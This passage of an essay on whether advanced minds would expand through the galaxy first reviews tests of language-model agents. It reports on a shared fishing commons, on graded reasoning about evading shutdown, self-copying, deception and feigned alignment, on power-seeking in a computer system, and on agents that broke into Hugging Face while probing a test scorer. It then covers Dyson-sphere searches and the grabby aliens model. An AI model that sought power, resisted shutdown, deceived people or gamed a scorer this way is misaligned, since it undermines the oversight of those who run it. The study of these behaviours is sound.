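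Suppose a lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold, and whatever the five agents leave each month doubles by the next, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes are left and the lake refills. If each takes 11, the lake has 90 tonnes in the second month, 70 in the third and 30 in the fourth, when the agents try to take 55 and empty it.

The best model in the original tests had a survival rate below 54%, and only the largest and most capable models ever managed the resource sustainably. These models were from early 2024, so we can't infer from this figure how well current models would do. Running all five agents on the same model wasn't enough to make them coordinate. Likewise, a civilisation of identical minds would not necessarily be a singleton if each mind acted separately.

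The agents may have failed partly because they didn't foresee the combined effect of their choices, so the researchers tried telling them how much each could take without shrinking the resource. Communication between agents was also key to success. Distant colonists would find it harder to get this information and to communicate.

Researchers have since studied how such agents govern themselves, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). An agreement that holds in a simulated commons could still fail when agents arrive that never joined it, which is the difficulty in Hanson's colonisation race.

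### Tests for instrumental goals

Other researchers test language models for the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, which has 76 tasks in six categories. A second model judges whether each answer contains reasoning associated with evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned with human wishes, or deception. Only the self-copying category concerns reproduction, and none is directly about gathering energy or materials, so a high score would be weak evidence of how much of the world's resources a model would use.

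Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used these tasks in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* to follow one model through training. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers released versions from many stages of training. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding. If training a model to pursue objectives encourages instrumental goals, those goals should become more common during this stage.

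Such answers became more common at first, but the increase didn't last. The model gave them on 25% of the tasks before an intermediate stage of training on preferred answers and 38% after it. The share peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12% by the end. With 76 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (16–36% for the starting version and 5–20% for the final one), but a task-by-task comparison supports the overall fall. In a larger version of the model, the share also fell, from 36% to 22%.

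The exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak, barely more than the 50% expected from random guessing. Alparslan and colleagues also warn that this kind of reasoning in an answer doesn't show that the model has a corresponding goal.

A change in the instructions can matter more than this training. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B Instruct gave instrumental answers to 82% of tasks when a short addition to the end of the prompt encouraged them, and to 3% when the addition discouraged them. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't change its aims because of such an addition, so the result suggests that the model was following the role it had been given, at least on these tasks. If so, whoever writes the instructions would have a large influence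 on whether the model tried to expand.

Watching what agents do gives more direct evidence than judging what they write. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports on models with access to a computer system where they could gain power, including by acquiring resources. An automatic judge found power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks. People checked 51 of the flagged cases, agreed with the judge on 40 and considered the other 11 harmless. If that proportion holds for all the flagged cases, the rate is closer to 1.4%.

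A low rate per task may still matter if people use agents widely. At 1.4%, a million similar tasks would include about 14,000 cases. But we can't assume that the rate in a test would hold in ordinary use, where the opportunities and instructions differ. Most power-seeking on a computer system would also fall far short of an attempt to spread without limit.

None of the models in these experiments is a superintelligence, which limits what we can conclude from high or low scores. The argument for gathering resources concerns agents that can find good long-term plans and carry them out. A weak model might never take extra resources because it can't work out how they would help, while a more capable model with the same goal would take them. A weak model might also take them only because its instructions resemble a story in which a character does so.

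Agents may also overreach while pursuing a narrow task, without seeking resources in general. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

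## What searches of the sky show

Nobody can experiment on a mind capable of taking over a galaxy, but if such minds already exist elsewhere, astronomers might be able to see what they have done. So far, astronomers have found nothing that they attribute to one.

### Looking for waste heat

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for civilisations by their heat. A civilisation that wanted more energy could put solar collectors around its star, an arrangement now called a Dyson sphere even if the collectors cover only part of the star. However the civilisation used the energy, it would eventually have to release nearly all of it as heat. Collectors at room temperature would glow most strongly in the infrared, at wavelengths near 10 micrometres, where ordinary stars are faint. This method can detect a civilisation that uses a lot of energy, but not one that occupies a region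 with a few idle machines.

In 2015 Roger Griffith, Wright and colleagues published a search of about 100,000 galaxies for waste heat from galaxy-wide civilisations, using images from NASA's infrared telescope WISE. The only earlier refereed search of this kind had covered 163 galaxies. For each galaxy, they estimated the largest share of its starlight that a civilisation could be turning into heat at between 100 and 600 kelvin. No galaxy had a share above 85%. Fifty could have shares above 50%, but these are probably natural galaxies in which dust absorbs the light of young stars and glows. A civilisation that gets its energy from something other than starlight could release up to 5.7 times as much energy as its galaxy's stars and still fall within the 85% limit.

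If none of 100,000 galaxies has a civilisation using more than 85% of its starlight, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 33,000 similar galaxies has one. This limit applies only to use above 85%, so it doesn't exclude a galaxy in which every tenth star has one of Ćirković's city-states using all of that star's light.

Other astronomers have searched individual stars in our own galaxy. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) looked for partial Dyson spheres in *Project Hephaistos*. Their earlier study of more than 100 million stars found that at most about one star in 100,000 could have a Dyson sphere of the kinds easiest to detect. At that limit, a galaxy of 100 billion stars could still have a million of them.

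The 2024 search began with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years. Suazo and colleagues kept the roughly 320,000 that WISE had detected clearly at both 12 and 22 micrometres, and compared them with 220,745 models of stars with Dyson spheres. The model spheres captured at least a tenth of their star's light and had temperatures between 100 and 700 kelvin, so the search wasn't designed to find spheres that captured less light or were colder. About 11,000 stars fitted a model well. After removing young stars in dusty clouds, weak measurements and blurred images of neighbouring objects, the researchers had seven candidates left. All were red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars.

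### Galaxies behind the candidates

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the seven candidates and three similar stars in *Project Hephaistos*. They looked like ordinary mature red dwarfs, and nothing in their visible light explained the extra infrared.

Dusty galaxies far behind the stars explain at least some of the candidates. At 12 micrometres, WISE blurs a point of light across about 6 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a galaxy almost directly behind a star can look like part of it. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) studied a radio source near candidate G. Red dwarfs rarely produce steady radio emission strong enough to detect, so a source like this suggests a galaxy with an active black hole.

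*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) checks nine candidates against older images and measurements. It reports clear contamination in two, weaker signs of it in five, and no obvious signs in candidates D and I. But *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports that James Webb Space Telescope observations of D and E show a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere that could explain the infrared would fit within about a hundredth of an arcsecond, so it would have appeared as part of the star. Because D had looked clean in the archives, a clean archival record is weak evidence that a candidate is real.

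The 2024 search's estimate of how often background galaxies would contaminate the infrared measurements of stars was too low. The researchers calculated that about one star in 80,000 would have a galaxy bright enough and close enough to affect WISE's measurements, but they applied that rate only to stars already detected at both infrared wavelengths, which gave just a few cases. Some of those stars may have been detected at both wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them added infrared light. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 cases, although this is too many, because other checks would have caught most of those galaxies. Zackrisson and colleagues think faint dusty galaxies could explain all seven original candidates, but nobody has confirmed this for each one.

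None of these searches could detect the quiet machine expansion that Ivliev describes. He recommends more searches for objects and cites a proposal to look for alien artefacts in photographs of the Moon.

### How rare the exceptions must be

Suppose a hundred civilisations arise in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Ninety-nine stay in their own planetary systems, and one expands until it has filled the rest. The expander then holds all but about a billionth of the galaxy's systems. Even if the others had each taken a thousand systems, together they would hold only about a millionth. An observer would see a galaxy full of expansion, although 99% of its civilisations had chosen to stay at home.

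As with self-replicating probes, restraint can explain an empty sky only if it has almost no exceptions. The infrared survey lets us estimate how few. If the average galaxy has produced N civilisations early enough for us to see the results, and a share p of them go on to use most of their galaxy's starlight, then a survey of 100,000 galaxies should find about 100,000 × N × p cases, as long as such cases are rare. Finding none implies, at 95% confidence, that

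N × p < 0.00003.

If there is one civilisation per galaxy, no more than one in 33,000 civilisations could expand in this way. If there are a thousand per galaxy, the limit is one in 33 million. But if only one galaxy in a million has ever produced a civilisation, every one of them could expand without breaking the limit. The survey limits only the number of civilisations per galaxy (N) multiplied by the fraction that expand (p), so it cannot distinguish minds that refuse to expand from minds that never arose.

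If expanders can cross between galaxies, even fewer are needed. According to Centauri Dreams, Kipping calculates that they could half fill the universe if they arose in one galaxy in 240,000, or in roughly one in a million if probes could have started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang.

Some writers therefore look for a cause that would stop every civilisation, whatever it wanted. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that errors in a probe's parts build up over generations until the lineage breaks down, so each civilisation's probes fill only a small sphere around it. But organisms have imperfect parts too, and life on Earth has lasted because working copies replace faulty ones. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would also need only two or three generations of probes.

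*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that intelligent civilisations can't sustain exponential growth. That is plausible, but they don't need exponential growth to fill a galaxy. If a civilisation's edge moved outward at a steady speed, its volume would grow with the cube of time, and its percentage growth rate would keep falling. From year 10 million to year 11 million, the volume would increase by only a third.

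### The grabby aliens model

Perhaps expanding civilisations are common enough to fill much of the universe but haven't reached us yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes loud civilisations, which expand fast, last a long time and visibly change what they occupy, from quiet ones, which lack at least one of these features. It models the loud ones as "grabby" civilisations that all expand at the same speed until they meet, and that prevent new civilisations like ours from arising in their territory.

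The model began with a puzzle about why we appeared when we did. Life may have to pass through several hard steps to produce a civilisation, each so unlikely that most planets run out of time. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely. Medical researchers use the same formula for cancer, which typically requires six or seven rare mutations in one cell.

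About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, and some will last about two thousand times as long. If their planets stay habitable, most civilisations should appear far in the future. In the paper's standard case, if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1% of civilisations would appear as early as ours. Grabby civilisations would explain why we are early. Once they have filled the universe, no other civilisation can arise in empty space, so any that does must arise before then.

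Hanson and colleagues estimate the model's three parameters as follows:

- **The number of hard steps, n.** If life completes its hard steps before a planet becomes uninhabitable, the average length of each step equals the average time left at the end. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total and has about 1.1 billion left, which suggests about four steps. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about 12. They use six as a middle estimate.
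- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** They assume that humanity could become grabby within about ten million years, so the present date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin. This fixes the overall rate.
- **The speed of expansion.** They infer this from the fact that we see no alien territory in the sky.

The faster a civilisation expands, the less time others have to see it coming. Suppose one begins expanding a billion light-years away. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, we would see its territory grow for 9 billion years before it reached us if it spread at a tenth of light speed, but for only about 110 million years at nine-tenths. Slow expanders should therefore fill large parts of our sky. We see no such territories, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light.

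On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the paper's galaxy density, this means their starting points are very roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart.

The model also implies that, with six hard steps, quiet civilisations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than ten thousand to one before we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy. If each lasts a million years, the ratio would have to be over ten million to one before we should expect one there today. Someone who thinks humanity has a good chance of spreading to other galaxies should therefore expect searches for quiet neighbours to fail.

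### How far to trust the model

Hanson and colleagues assume in their model that some civilisations expand, and don't test whether they would want to. They justify this by arguing that selection on Earth has repeatedly favoured expansion, among cultures and organisations as well as species. Their model needs only a few civilisations to expand, but all their evidence that any do comes from Earth.

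The puzzle of why we appeared so early may not be real either. Planets around red dwarfs might be uninhabitable because of flares or the early loss of their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues answer that this assumes advanced life must develop much as it did on Earth, and that ocean planets would avoid most of these problems. Yet if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, their own calculation with six steps puts us in roughly the first tenth of civilisations. That would be only mildly surprising, and would give us little reason to believe in unseen aliens.

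The estimate of speed fails if alien territory looks almost the same as empty space. Hanson and colleagues accept this, and suggest searching the sky for the faint circular borders of such territory. Ivliev doubts that expansion would be visible at all. If it would not be, an empty-looking sky is weak evidence about whether expansion is happening.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* raises a different objection. Kipping finds that a half-filled universe is at a tipping point, where slightly faster or more frequent expansion would fill nearly all of it, so it might seem an unlikely coincidence that we live while the universe is about half full. This objection is weaker against Hanson's model, because the hard steps mean that few civilisations arise long before the universe begins to fill, and no new ones can arise once it is full. Most would begin while it was filling, as we would have.

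### The chance that there is nobody else

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that our failure to detect other civilisations needs no special explanation, because we should never have been confident that they existed. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the rate at which stars form, the share of planets where life begins and how long civilisations last. They use a single best guess for each factor, as though they were certain of it.

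In a simple example, the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for all of them gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is practically zero. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

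Sandberg and colleagues use ranges based on current science to estimate a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before taking searches of the sky into account. The infrared survey raises these chances to 66% and 54%, if we assume an even chance that galaxy-wide civilisations are possible and a 1% chance that any given civilisation becomes one.

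The 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe comes entirely from doubt about how easily life begins, which the estimate allows to vary over many tens of orders of magnitude. If life always began on suitable planets, even the lowest values allowed for every other factor would give one detectable civilisation per 100,000 galaxies, leaving no chance that we are alone. Anyone confident that life starts easily would therefore have reason to reject the 38%, but that confidence would be hard to justify because nobody has observed life starting anywhere.

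### Comparing the explanations

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much seeing no expansion should change our confidence in each explanation. We multiply each explanation's prior (the probability we gave it beforehand) by the chance of seeing no expansion if that explanation is true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

If minds almost never expand, as Ćirković suggests, we can put the chance of silence at 0.9, since a single exception could break it. If minds are very rare, the chance is practically 1. If fast expansion is under way, as Hanson proposes, the chance depends on the speed. In one of the paper's scenarios, with expansion at three-quarters of light speed, between a quarter and three-quarters of new grabby civilisations see no others, so 0.5 is a reasonable figure. For comparison, the table also includes the possibility that visible expansion is common, which would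 make silence very unlikely, say 0.001. The last three columns use different priors and give each possibility's probability before and after taking the silence into account.

| Explanation | Chance of silence | Equal priors | Favouring restraint | Favouring rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds almost never expand | 0.9 | 25% → 37% | 60% → 78% | 5% → 9% |
| Minds are very rare | 1 | 25% → 42% | 10% → 14% | 40% → 77% |
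| Expansion hasn't reached us | 0.5 | 25% → 21% | 10% → 7% | 15% → 14% |
| Visible expansion is common | 0.001 | 25% → 0.04% | 20% → 0.03% | 40% → 0.08% |

Because searches have found nothing, expansion is very unlikely to be both common and visible. But the result changes the odds between any two of the other explanations by a factor of two at most, so people who disagreed about them before the searches will still disagree. If minds are very rare, an empty sky is not evidence about what they would want.

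The requirement that almost no civilisation be an exception mainly affects the prior probability of restraint. If civilisations are common and 99% of them stay at home, the other 1% would still expand visibly, so that view belongs in the table's last row. The first row requires nearly every civilisation to follow the same rule for billions of years, and it is reasonable to give that a low prior probability.

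Defenders of restraint could borrow a method from Sandberg and colleagues, who accept that their conclusion about how rare life is could change if the share of civilisations that become detectable were extremely uncertain. Suppose each galaxy has produced a thousand civilisations, and the share that expand could be anywhere from all of them to one in a trillion, with every factor of ten equally likely. The infrared survey would rule out shares above about one in 33 million, but shares below that held 37% of the probability before the survey. However, such tiny shares seem less plausible for preferences than for chemistry, because a reaction may need many molecules to come together by chance, while a civilisation may only need its preferences to change.

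Our own existence may also be evidence. The self-indication assumption, which philosophers dispute, gives a hypothesis more weight the more observers like us it implies. Hanson and colleagues note that this favours hypotheses with many quiet civilisations for each grabby one, in proportion to that ratio. The assumption could therefore raise the probability of restraint far more than the silence of the sky does.

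Discovering life that began independently on another planet would make it much harder to explain the silence by saying that life rarely starts. Intelligence could still be rare, because the unlikely steps could come after life begins. Finding the remains of many civilisations that never left home would be much stronger evidence for restraint than an empty sky is.
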